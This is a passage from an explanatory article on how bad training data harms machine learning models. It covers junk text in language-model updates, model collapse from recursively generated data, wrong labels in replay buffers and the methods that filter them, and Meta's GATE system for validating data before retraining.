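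Junk posts might also produce a common shift, for example towards short answers. That would fit the strong effect of a few instruction examples on RULER scores, but nobody seems to have looked for such a shift in the damaged Llama model.

A company that still has the old weights can also combine them with the new ones:

merged weights = c × updated weights + (1 − c) × original weights

The model keeps the whole update when c is 1 and none of it when c is 0. *Thomson* (2026) used this method after training a finished model further on text from a specialized field. A suitable value of c recovered most of the general ability lost in the further training. After the final tuning, the merged model was better than one without the further training, both in the specialized field and in general. Lower learning rates and shorter training did not achieve this. The text was carefully selected, so it is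 still unknown whether merging can keep the useful part of an update that contained junk.

### Junk mixed in from the start

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the junk-text experiment or published a direct rebuttal. The nearest evidence against a general danger from junk is in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). They trained models from scratch on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept about 2%. Filtering helped when models were trained with little computing, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted good text better when trained on the unfiltered text.

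They then added web pages with the words in random order. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, got worse. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better than it did without the scrambled pages, except with the most extreme mixture, which contained eight times as much scrambled text as normal text. The model trained on that mixture was still improving when they stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can distinguish the two kinds of text and still learn from the scrambled text which words tend to occur together.

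These results are compatible with the damage to Llama. The models trained on mixed collections saw normal text throughout training, whereas the damaged Llama saw only junk in its update. The recovery under the second definition, when one fifth of the posts were high-quality, also suggests that a little good text in the same update can matter a great deal. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may not reveal skipped reasoning or weaker safety. Their finding also requires a lot of computing. They predict that a full collection of 240 trillion tokens may become better than a filtered one at around 10^30 operations, which by their formula is about 11,000 times the computing needed to train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

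### Models trained on earlier models' output

Much as the spam filter in the first example could learn from its own uncorrected verdicts, a language model can train on web text that earlier models generated. Over several generations, this can make the models steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) claimed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on such output "causes irreversible defects". Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output may have hardly any variety left.

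Rare cases can disappear by chance when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose a company trains a text generator on 1,000 customer messages, one of them in Welsh, and the generator learns the proportions perfectly. It writes 1,000 new messages, and the next generator trains only on those. The chance that none of them is in Welsh is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If that happens, the next generator gives Welsh a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If two are in Welsh instead, the next generator writes two on average, but the actual number again varies by chance.

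Welsh disappears from about 73% of such chains within five generations and from about 84% within ten. A language that starts with ten messages disappears within ten generations in about 18% of chains, and one that starts with a hundred almost never does. These losses happen without an error at any step, and each batch looks normal compared with the previous one.

If each training set also includes a random tenth of the original messages, the Welsh message has a one-in-ten chance of returning in every generation, even after it has disappeared. If the company keeps all the originals and adds the new messages, the share of Welsh can shrink but never reaches zero. "Irreversible" is therefore accurate for a chain of models that is never trained on the original data again. The loss is irrecoverable only if the company has deleted the Welsh message and no customer ever writes in Welsh again.

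Shumailov and colleagues also tested a 125-million-parameter language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the same articles, and trained the next generation on those. Later models trained without the original text still learned part of the task but performed worse. The researchers found only minor degradation when they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

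### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new set of stories as large as the first, and the next model started from random weights. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose from generation to generation. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test came from models.)

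For linear models, they proved that the error stays within a fixed limit if the data accumulates. Suppose that fitting one generation adds one unit of squared error. With replacement, each generation adds another full unit, which makes 10 units after ten generations and 100 after a hundred. With accumulation, the ith set of data is only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so it adds at most about 1/i² of a unit:

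1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. More data alone does not keep the sum bounded. If the training set grows at the same pace but contains only the latest model's output, the terms are 1/i and the sum keeps growing slowly, reaching 2.9 after ten generations and 5.2 after a hundred.

A drawback of accumulating data is that the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Models that generate faces also got slightly worse even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from their pictures.

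Other work finds that the remaining error matters. In the linear models of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), the harm from model-written data disappears only if its share of the training set shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise describes accumulation as giving a worse final model than real data alone. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. A total error of 1.65 units counts as collapse if the term means any increase over training on real data, but not if it means an error that grows without limit.

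Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, argue that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their data after each generation. They point out that in an earlier version of the OPT-125m test, the error levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real danger. Average error can hide this loss, as with the single class of blurred images.

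*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a chain without any real data deteriorates when a bell curve is fitted repeatedly, and finds that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But no percentage is safe for every kind of model. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors continued to build up in diffusion models, which are common in image generation, when 10% of each round's data was fresh and real. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that under standard assumptions the share of real data can even shrink towards zero without collapse if each round has enough samples. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the share of real data, the quality of the first model and how the training set grows.

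Some developers now design their training to limit lasting damage from bad data. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps the original examples and all later ones, and has a strong, verified labeller answer each new question before it enters the training set. Every round starts from the same base model instead of the previous round's weights, so a bad round can harm the next one only through the stored data, which people can inspect and correct more easily than weights.

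## Wrong labels in a store of past examples

Keeping old data can protect a model from forgetting and collapse, but only if the data is correct. A replay buffer repeats everything it holds, including wrong labels, long after the batch they came from.

### How a store repeats its errors

Suppose a network trains for 10,000 steps, and at each step the replay buffer adds 32 of its 500 stored examples to the new data. If the buffer's contents stay the same, the network sees each stored example about 640 times, but each example from the stream only once. If 40% of the stored labels are wrong, the network trains on the same 200 wrong labels throughout, and a large network can memorize them. The new data may contain just as large a share of wrong labels, but they come with different images each time, so random errors partly cancel out.

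Even one wrong figure in the store can keep an estimate from recovering. Suppose the company updates its message-size estimate twice a night at a learning rate of 0.1, once with the new figure and once with a random figure from a store of ten. The true average is 50 kilobytes, but one of the ten stored figures is the faulty 60. The estimate then stays about 0.5 kilobytes too high on average for as long as that figure remains in the store. Without a store, the error fell below 0.1 kilobytes after 22 nights. Restoring an older estimate would help only briefly, because updates from the store would push it up again.

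Many systems fill the store by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being stored. With a store of 500, the nth example enters with probability 500/n and replaces a stored one at random, so each stored example has a 1/n chance of being replaced. If a fault ends after 10,000 examples, about half of the errors then in the store remain after 20,000 examples in total, and about a tenth remain after 100,000. As with the running average, errors leave more slowly the longer the stream has run.

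Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, measured how wrong labels affect what a network remembers from earlier training. They split CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five pairs of classes that a network learned one after another with replay, and randomly mislabeled up to 60% of the images. On MNIST, the network forgot the first pair faster when more labels were wrong, while on CIFAR-10 it forgot quickly at every noise level. The incoming data also contained wrong labels, so this experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the store.

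Ullah, Choi and Kim (2026), in *BBR-Net*, corrupted only the stored examples. They trained a network to outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images, first on a clean data set, CAMUS, and then on a noisier one, CardiacNet, while replaying some of the CAMUS images. After the first stage, they shifted, shrank or enlarged the outlines (masks) in the stored copies. They measured forgetting as the drop in overlap between predicted and correct regions on CAMUS, where 1 is perfect overlap. Forgetting rose from 0.011 with clean masks to 0.025 with moderate damage and 0.052 with severe damage. The CardiacNet score did not fall, so testing only on new data would not have revealed the problem.

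In the paper's main comparison, a network without replay lost 0.581, so even a badly damaged store preserved most of the old skill. But these masks still covered roughly the right regions, while a wrong class label is entirely incorrect.

### Sorting images without their labels

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Self-Purified Replay, uses the images themselves to judge the labels:

1. New images and their labels wait in a temporary buffer, which holds 500 for CIFAR-10.
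2. When the buffer is full, a network trains on the waiting images without their labels. It receives two altered copies of each image, for example with different cropping or colours, and learns to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones.
3. For each class, the method builds a graph that links the images carrying that label. The more similar the features of two images, the stronger their link.
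4. Each image gets a centrality score, which is high if the image has strong links to other high-scoring images.
5. A mixture model treats the scores as coming from two overlapping groups and estimates each image's chance of belonging to the higher-scoring one, which is presumably the clean one. The method does this for several random versions of the graph, in which weak links often drop out, and averages the results.
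6. Images enter a second, purified buffer with that probability. Once it is full, those with the lowest chance of being clean leave.

The formula for the score is

centrality of an image = (1/λ) × sum over linked images of (similarity × centrality)

where λ is the same for all images in the graph. Suppose four images carry the label "cat". Three are cats with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fourth is a dog with a similarity of 0.1 to each cat. The dog's centrality comes to 0.19 times that of a cat, which makes it easy to spot.

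The network that will make the predictions also trains without labels, on the images in both buffers, so it cannot learn from wrong labels at this stage. A copy of this network then trains with labels, on the purified buffer only, to become the final classifier.

The table gives percent accuracy after training on all five pairs, with 20%, 40% and 60% of the labels wrong. The stores held 300 digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images. The reweighting method in the second row also used 1,000 examples with trusted labels, which gave it an advantage.

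| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 58.6 / 41.8 / 27.2 | 19.6 / 18.5 / 16.8 |
| Reservoir sampling with reweighting | 80.6 / 72.9 / 60.3 | 29.3 / 22.7 / 16.5 |
| Learning without labels, no filter | 81.5 / 69.2 / 43.0 | 40.1 / 31.4 / 22.4 |
| Filter only | 80.1 / 79.0 / 77.4 | 36.5 / 35.7 / 32.5 |
| Self-Purified Replay (both) | 85.4 / 86.7 / 84.8 | 43.9 / 43.0 / 40.0 |

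The filter mattered most when noise was heavy. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, it removed 70.5% of the noise, which would leave about 12% of the labels in the purified buffer wrong. Two earlier filters, which detect wrong labels from how a network's training proceeds, would have left 30% and 33% wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute the earlier filters' poor results to having few examples available at one time.

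An accuracy of 43% is still low for CIFAR-10, but the same method reached only 44.3% with entirely correct labels. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from learning the classes in sequence with a small store.

### Why a low loss becomes a poor guide

Many filters treat a low loss early in training as a sign that a label is probably right, because networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. This works best when training starts from random weights. A network that continues from an old model already has useful features and adapts quickly, so it soon fits the wrong labels too. For stored examples, the difference in loss between correct and wrong labels may disappear, because the network has already trained on them many times.

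In *May the Forgetting Be with You*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary replay on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. While the network was learning its second pair of classes, stored examples with right and wrong labels had practically the same loss. They also tested PuriDivER, an earlier method that tries to keep its store both clean and varied. Its accuracy rose by an average of 8.36 points when they stopped it from changing its store after the first pass over each new set of classes. Later passes had apparently been making the store worse, because losses no longer distinguished right labels from wrong ones.

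### Pausing replay so that errors show

Alternate Experience Replay restores the difference in loss between correctly and wrongly labelled examples by letting the network forget for a while. It trains on each new set of classes for many epochs and replays the stored examples only in every other epoch. In an epoch without replay, the loss stays fairly low on stored examples with correct labels but rises steeply on those with wrong labels.

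Suppose that after an epoch with replay, the network gives a correct stored label a probability of 95% and a wrong one 90%. The losses are 0.05 and 0.11, too close to tell reliably which label is wrong. If an epoch without replay lowers the probabilities to 85% and 20%, the losses become 0.16 and 1.61.

The method changes the store only during these pauses. It draws new examples from the 25% of each new batch with the lowest loss. To make room, it removes stored examples at random, with chances that depend on their loss. Among the classes it is currently learning, it is more likely to remove high-loss examples, because their labels may be wrong. Among earlier classes, it is more likely to remove low-loss examples, so that the store keeps the difficult ones. When the pause ends, the method restores the weights it saved at the start, which undoes the forgetting but means that half of the training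 on each set of classes serves only to clean the store.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% random noise, ordinary replay reached 14.6% accuracy, the modified PuriDivER 37.6% and Alternate Experience Replay 38.6%. Adding a round of training on the store at the end of each task raised Alternate Experience Replay's accuracy to 40.3%. This round partly replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions.

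That extra round raised the average gain over the best competitor from 1.50 points to 4.71. Without it, the modified PuriDivER was slightly better in three of the seven settings in the main comparison. But the competitors also trained on their stores at the end of each task, so 4.71 is the fairer figure.

At 60% noise, the improvement came from three additions to ER-ACE, a replay method with an adjusted loss. ER-ACE alone scored 11.7%. Keeping high-loss examples out of the store raised this to 20.0%, adding the pauses raised it to 24.2%, and adding the removal rule raised it to 26.3%. The ordinary low-loss filter therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, despite its weaknesses.

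The method is also much faster than Self-Purified Replay, which trains its networks for about 7,000 steps whenever the temporary buffer fills up. Millunzi and colleagues estimate that Self-Purified Replay would take more than 119 hours on one pair of CIFAR-10 classes in their setting, compared with about 16 minutes for their own method. When they cut Self-Purified Replay's training to a practical length, it reached only 26.3% at 40% noise, against 63.7% for their method. This comparison is weak, however, because Self-Purified Replay received so little of its intended training.

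### Errors made by people and machines

Random wrong labels are easier to find than many of the wrong labels in real data. *EARL* (Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2026) extends their earlier method and tests it on labels from several sources. The first three rows of the table use CIFAR-100 images, and the last uses animal photographs from the web. Every test used a store of 2,000 examples, and the last two columns give accuracy in percent.

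| Source of the labels | Share wrong | ER-ACE | ER-ACE with EARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with random errors added | 40% | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| Paid human annotators | 40.2% | 34.7 | 38.5 |
| CLIP, a model that matches images to text | 35.3% | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Web searches | 8% | 37.3 | 38.7 |

EARL added 18 points with random errors but less than 4 with human ones, even though the share of wrong labels was nearly the same. Ordinary replay did better with human errors, so there was less to repair. Human errors are probably also harder to detect, because people tend to confuse classes that look alike. A test of forgetting supports this for machine errors. The researchers trained a network on one half of CIFAR-100 and then on the other. The network took about 16 epochs to stop giving the wrong labels from the first half when the errors were random, but 39 when they were CLIP's. A pause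 of one epoch may be too short to expose many of CLIP's mistakes.

EARL also worked on text. A model learned six language tasks in sequence, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 5,000 examples in the store. With 40% of the labels wrong, EARL raised the share of correct labels in the store from 64% to 90% and the model's accuracy from 54.9% to 63.0%.

With no wrong labels, EARL only lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.1% to 49.8%. It raised accuracy by 1 point at 5% noise, 4 at 10% and 13 at 20%. A company that doesn't know how noisy its labels are would risk little accuracy by using EARL, though it would still pay for the training that the method discards.

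### Choosing what to replay

A cleaner store protects against wrong labels, and so does replaying the stored examples selectively. Some replay methods, however, try out the next update, measure how much it would raise the loss on each stored example, and replay those with the largest increases. If the labels are correct, these are the examples the model is about to forget. If a label is wrong, a rising loss may mean that the model is improving, in which case replaying the example would reverse the improvement.

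SPHERE, a method from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, checks each increase against those of similar examples:

adjusted increase = (own increase + n × neighbours' average increase) / (1 + n)

Here n grows with the number and closeness of the example's neighbours. If an update would raise one example's loss by 2.0 but lower its neighbours' losses by 0.1 on average, and n is 4, the adjusted increase is only 0.32. If the loss would rise by 0.6 for every example in a group of similar ones, the adjusted increase stays at 0.6, so this group gets more replay than the single example. SPHERE then spreads the extra replay over the store, penalising shifts between dissimilar examples, and keeps some replay for every example.

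Sun and colleagues added SPHERE to four existing methods. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 after a single pass over the data, with 2,000 stored examples. They did not report a result for PuriDivER with clean labels.

| Method | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay | 19.6 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Random replay with SPHERE | 20.9 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
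| ER-ACE | 20.4 | 16.8 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| ER-ACE with SPHERE | 18.7 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| X-DER | 20.2 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| X-DER with SPHERE | 20.7 | 19.6 | 16.1 | 10.9 |
| PuriDivER | not reported | 38.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| PuriDivER with SPHERE | not reported | 39.2 | 39.1 | 36.2 |

SPHERE raised the accuracy of all four methods by 0.6 to 4.0 points at 40% and 60% noise. With clean labels it lowered ER-ACE's accuracy by 1.7 points, though results varied by about 3 points between runs. PuriDivER did far better than the other three even without SPHERE. It estimates which stored labels are clean and trains further on the store, so identifying wrong labels and using the store more fully seem to matter more than choosing what to replay.

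Sun and colleagues also applied SPHERE to a language model that learned to write programs by trial and error. The model earned a reward when a program passed one visible test, so a faulty program could earn a reward too, and that reward would act much like a wrong label. Judged by the full set of tests, the model solved 49.1% of the problems with SPHERE and 42.8% with random replay. But it still solved 48.6% when the researchers shuffled SPHERE's information about which problems were similar, so comparing neighbours explains little of SPHERE's gain over random replay.

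### Waiting before storing

Some labels become more accurate over time. Malware detectors often learn from services such as VirusTotal, which collect the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Those verdicts can change for weeks or months as analysts learn more about a new file. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) found that storing such labels immediately significantly harmed its detector, because replay repeatedly trained it on the early mistakes. SEED therefore waits 1, 3 or 11 months before adding new examples to the replay buffer. The paper tested this delay with 10% to 80% of the labels wrong and concluded that it makes learning more stable.

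Waiting needs no filter and does not exclude unusual examples, but it works only if somebody corrects the labels in the meantime. A one-week delay would have suited the spam filter, because the engineers had fixed Wednesday's fault by Friday and would have had time to correct the labels before any entered the store. The delay would not have prevented the bad update on Wednesday night. Waiting also leaves the store out of date, and 11 months is a long delay in a field where attackers constantly change their programs.

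### Correct examples that look like errors

The dog gets a low score in the graph of cats because it resembles none of the others. A correctly labelled cat in an unusual pose would get the same score if its similarity to the rest were also 0.1. A filter that removes the dog will tend to remove that cat too, so filtering out wrong labels often leaves a store less varied.

The cost is visible when all the labels are correct. Self-Purified Replay then scored 85.5% on MNIST and 44.3% on CIFAR-10, while the version without the filter scored 88.9% and 47.4%. The filter also lowered accuracy on WebVision, a collection of web images with real labelling errors, from 48.0% to 40.0%. The effect depended on the class:

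| Class | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 46.4 | 26.8 |
| Spiral | 23.2 | 9.0 |
| ATM | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| Frog | 52.4 | 55.0 |

Frogs look much alike, so the filter could detect pictures wrongly labelled "frog". Pictures correctly labelled "cinema" can show a street front, an auditorium or a screen, so they have no common centre for the filter to find.

How strict a filter should be depends on the amount of noise. In EARL's tests on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, ruling out 90% of each batch instead of 75% raised the share of correct labels in the store from 87% to 90%, and accuracy from 26.3% to 30.7%. At 40% noise, the same change left the share at 98% and lowered accuracy from 40.4% to 39.4%. There were few errors left to remove, so the stricter rule probably discarded useful examples instead.

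Alternate Experience Replay and EARL try to keep the store both correctly labeled and varied. They filter out high-loss examples from the current classes and protect high-loss examples from earlier ones. This assumes that the wrong labels are removed before the network moves on to new classes. Any that remain will tend to have a high loss, so the rule for earlier classes will protect them too. This matters little when 98% of the stored labels are correct, but at 87%, about 260 of 2,000 are wrong, and those examples may be among the last removed.

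Using forgetting to separate rare examples from errors has some theoretical support. Millunzi and colleagues cite a proof for linear models that first fit data with some wrong labels and then train on clean data. Under certain conditions, such a model eventually forgets the wrong labels but still classifies the rare examples correctly. In their own experiments, however, the later data is also noisy and contains different classes, so the proof does not directly apply.

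Deliberately storing difficult examples can also do little to prevent forgetting. BBR-Net favours images with complex boundaries between the parts of the heart, which worked well when the clean data set came first. When the noisy one came first, the network's forgetting score was 0.595, nearly as bad as the 0.610 without replay. Ullah and colleagues blame the noisy outlines, but random replay drew on the same outlines and scored only 0.040. The selection rule must have made the difference, perhaps because bad outlines often look complex and so filled the store.

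Researchers who work on coresets, small selections meant to stand in for a whole data set, have another way to distinguish useful difficulty from error. *EARL* describes one such method, CSReL, which compares the current model with a separately trained reference model:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

Suppose two candidates for the store both have a loss of 3.0. If the reference model's loss on the first is 0.4, a model can learn that example, and storing it could reduce the loss by up to 2.6. If the reference model's loss on the second is 2.8, that example's label is probably wrong, and storing it would gain almost nothing. The comparison fails if the reference model has memorized the wrong label, or if it has seen too few examples of a rare kind to get them right.

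Discarding a suspect example from a store is riskier than giving it less weight in a single update, as a learner without a store can do. If the store is the only record of the old data, deleting its only example of a rare kind could permanently lose that knowledge. A wrong label that stays in the store keeps doing damage, but someone can still correct it later, and methods such as ErrorEraser try to remove what the model has already learned from it. The company could therefore stop replaying suspect examples but keep them until a person has reviewed them. According to Amalapuram and colleagues, a security analyst can review about 80 malware samples a day. At that rate, one person would need just over six days to check a store of 500 examples.

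## Checking data before retraining at Meta

At Meta, a single day's data for one model can fill several petabytes (millions of gigabytes), far too much to check by hand. Each example has tens of thousands of features, the input values the model uses to make predictions. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic check that Meta built to find faults in such data before models train on it.

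Meta uses machine learning models for tasks such as ranking posts and videos. As a model runs, the system logs its inputs and predictions. Every few hours or days, a training job trains the model on the latest logged data, except for a small held-out set. If the new version has a low loss on the held-out set, it replaces the old one. Shankar and colleagues call each round "retraining", so the word here can include incremental updates.

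### One bug, two falls in performance

Suppose the sound fails in a new release of the Facebook app. Features that depend on sound, such as whether a video is muted, are wrong for everyone who has installed the release, and the model that ranks their news feed gets worse. The next training jobs fit the model to the wrong values. When engineers repair the sound, the features become correct again, but the model has adapted to the wrong ones, so its performance falls a second time.

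A model with two weights can show this. Suppose 90% of video views have the sound on. Viewers finish 60% of those videos and 20% of muted ones, or 56% overall. The model has a base weight and a weight for "muted", turns their sum into a probability as the spam filter does, and predicts both rates correctly. Then a fault logs every view as muted.

| Stage | Average prediction | Videos actually finished |
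|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 56% | 56% |
| Fault begins, old model still in use | 20% | 56% |
| Fault continues, model retrained on faulty data | 56% | 56% |
| Fault repaired, same model | 75% | 56% |

Retraining from the old weights raises the base weight and the weight for muted views equally, as the wrongly recorded foreign invoice did, until the model predicts 56% for a muted view. After the repair, most views arrive with the sound on, so only the base weight applies, and it is now too high. The model predicts 77% for these views instead of 60%, and 56% for muted ones instead of 20%.

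Both kinds of view are common, so further training on clean data would soon correct this small model. Shankar and colleagues write that the cycle of errors in real systems is hard to recover from, but they do not measure how long recovery takes.

### Why held-out data does not reveal the fault

The held-out examples come from the same days as the training examples, so they probably contain the same fault. In the video example, every held-out view is logged as muted and 56% of the videos are finished, so the retrained model passes. The old model, which was correct before the fault, predicts 20% and would do badly on the same test. Engineers at Meta often need more than a couple of hours to find a bug and release a fix, and by then a model may already have trained on the faulty data.

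Testing on live users has the same weakness while the fault lasts. The engineers interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) consistently said that nothing replaces checking a model in production, for instance with A/B tests, which give different users different versions. But an A/B test run during the sound fault would favour the retrained model. Sadeghian and colleagues similarly reason that accuracy on corrupted inputs is uninformative, so their policy stops testing a new model once the policy detects corruption.

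Testing the model on held-out data saved from before the fault would reveal the damage. But a model that had correctly learned a real change would also score worse on that data. The trusted-label defence for SpamBayes has the same drawback. Shankar and colleagues therefore check the data as well as the model.

### What counts as corrupted

They call one day's data a partition, and they consider a partition corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse at the next time step by more than a margin that the engineers choose. The margin might be a 5% drop in accuracy compared with the average of the last seven days.

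This definition leaves out harmless errors. With tens of thousands of features, some are almost always broken, but a model can lose an unimportant one without getting noticeably worse. The definition has two weaknesses. Correct data can meet it if users' behaviour suddenly changes and the model's performance drops. It also covers only the next time step, so a day in the middle of a long fault may not count, because the retrained model is used on data with the same fault the following day.

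A gate is a check that can stop a new version of a model from replacing the old one. Blocking too often leaves users with a stale model, which does more harm the older it gets, and blocking too rarely gives them a broken one. These errors are measured by recall, the share of corrupted partitions that set off an alert, and precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A gate that raises ten alerts in a month and catches all four corrupted daily partitions has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%.

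A gate that blocks too many new models can do more harm than having no gate. Sadeghian and colleagues started with a policy that retrains whenever a detector raises an alarm, then required every new model to pass a two-stage trial. When one retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, the trial lowered the net benefit on 11 of 13 data streams and raised it on one. The trial had rejected many models that would have been improvements.

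### The alert that engineers silenced

Meta already checked that values had the right type and lay within permitted limits. These checks would miss the sound fault, since "muted" is a permitted value. Engineers could also set an alert on completeness, the share of examples in which a feature has a value. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the alert notified the engineer on call.

The alert raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it, which reduced its recall to zero in practice. They had preferred a single threshold for all features, although features differ in how much they normally vary and how much the model depends on them. For example, if a feature is present in 1% of examples and drops to 0.6%, its completeness has fallen by 40%, but only 0.4% of the examples have changed. Some engineers improved precision by adjusting thresholds by hand, but this took months,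 the best threshold varied widely between data sets, and they eventually gave up on the method.

The same threshold was also too loose for steady features. If completeness falls from 0.98 to 0.95, it has dropped by only 3%, but the number of missing values has more than doubled.

### Rolling limits and 10,000 features

A better check compares each feature with its own recent past:

normal range = average of the last seven days ± z × standard deviation of those days

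z is the number of standard deviations from the average that the check allows. Suppose a feature's completeness over seven days was 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. The average is 0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.008. If z is 3, the lower limit is 0.956, so a value of 0.95 triggers an alert. The range is wider for a feature that normally varies more.

This works for one feature but raises too many false alarms for 10,000. If values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of sound ones lie more than three standard deviations from the average. With 10,000 independent features, that means about 27 false alarms a day. The real number is higher because the true average and standard deviation are unknown. When both are estimated from only seven values, a sound value falls outside the range about 3% of the time, which means roughly 300 false alarms a day.

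Many features at Meta are also correlated, because engineers often derive them from the same event, such as whether someone watched a video for at least one, two or five seconds. One unusual day shifts all of these features together and sets off a burst of alerts.

Shankar and colleagues also tried comparing each feature's whole distribution with its average over the past week. The widely used Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures only the largest gap between two distributions, and it raised many false alarms. The Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps along the whole distribution, worked better. But judging whether a distance was significant took so much computing that the test was impractical for more than about 10,000 features.

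### How GATE works

Their own method, GATE, monitors groups of related features instead of single ones:

1. Each day, it summarises every feature with six statistics: completeness, average, standard deviation, approximate number of different values, share of the most common value, and Wasserstein distance from the previous day. Later steps use only these summaries, not the petabytes of raw data.
2. From about a month of summaries, it works out which features' statistics tend to change together and assigns each feature to one cluster.
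3. It converts each statistic into a score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its seven-day average in either direction. It then averages the scores within each cluster. With 200 clusters, a day becomes a list of 1,200 numbers.
4. It measures how far the new day's list is from those of earlier days, leaving out days known to be corrupted, and averages the distances to the closest ones. If the result is unusually large, it alerts an engineer, who can block the new model.

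The last step prevents alerts about ordinary weekly patterns. Many features may differ from their seven-day average every Saturday, but the scores resemble those of earlier Saturdays, so the distance stays small.

The averaging in the third step keeps isolated anomalies from triggering alerts. In a cluster of 100 features, the average score on a normal day is around 0.8. A sound fault that moves all 100 features by four standard deviations raises the average to 4, while a single feature moving by ten raises it only to about 0.9.

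The same averaging could hide a serious fault. Shankar and colleagues note that an engineering bug typically breaks one feature. Related features may change too, especially if the system calculates them from the broken one. If they don't, GATE could miss the fault even when the model relies heavily on the broken feature. GATE does not weight features by importance, because many models have no clear importance scores and any scores would change with frequent retraining.

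After an alert, GATE can list the clusters with the highest scores and the features in them. In one case, engineers had searched for several days for the cause of a drop in a model's performance. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual statistic. Many of the features in GATE's most unusual cluster had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

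### The Instagram study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram systems that predict whether a user will click on recommended media. Each data set had at least 20,000 features. According to *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, the October 2023 conference version of the paper, one set covered 5 June to 5 July 2022 and the other 15 July to 15 August.

A day counted as a failure if the model's loss rose too far above its weekly average, if its predicted probabilities were too far off, or if clicks fell too sharply. The researchers used three sets of thresholds, from mild to severe. Under these, 33%, 23% and 17% of days were failures in the first system, and 59%, 47% and 44% in the second.

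The main baseline was a general method for finding data errors that Sergey Redyuk and colleagues published in 2021. It also compares a day's statistics with those of earlier days, but it treats all features equally and does not measure changes against the past week. According to Shankar and colleagues, it rescales each day's statistics to lie between 0 and 1. In their example, one feature's average falls from 284,448 to 300, while another's stays at 1,993. After rescaling, the unchanged average appears to jump from 0.007 to 1 because it is now the largest of the day's values.

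They compared precision at the threshold where each method caught 90% of failures. GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's on the first system and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times. They also tested simpler checks on completeness, standard deviations and the Wasserstein distance. On the first system, GATE was about twice as precise as any of these under the two milder definitions of failure, but the Wasserstein test matched it under the severe one. GATE took about 5 seconds to score a day of data, or 50 if it also had to form the clusters.

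The gain was smaller on the second system partly because that system failed often. Under the mildest definition of failure, a gate that raised an alert every day would have been right 59% of the time, so no method could be more than 1.7 times as precise. When Shankar and colleagues averaged precision over all thresholds, the baseline did better than GATE on this system. They suggest that the baseline may be the better choice where failures are common, because corrupted days then no longer look unusual.

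These results come from few failures. Under the severe definition, failures make up 17% of a month, or about five days, and a method must catch all five to reach a recall of 90%. A single hard-to-detect day can therefore change the measured precision considerably. A fall in clicks also counted as a failure even if the data was correct, so the figures do not show precisely how well GATE detects faulty data. The study also did not measure how much Instagram's recommendations would have improved if engineers had acted on every alert.

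GATE also needs enough days of past data for comparison. Its alerts seemed almost random during its first week on a new system, so simple rules such as the 30% limit may be more useful at first. Simple rules may also be better for models with only a few features.

### Errors that daily summaries miss

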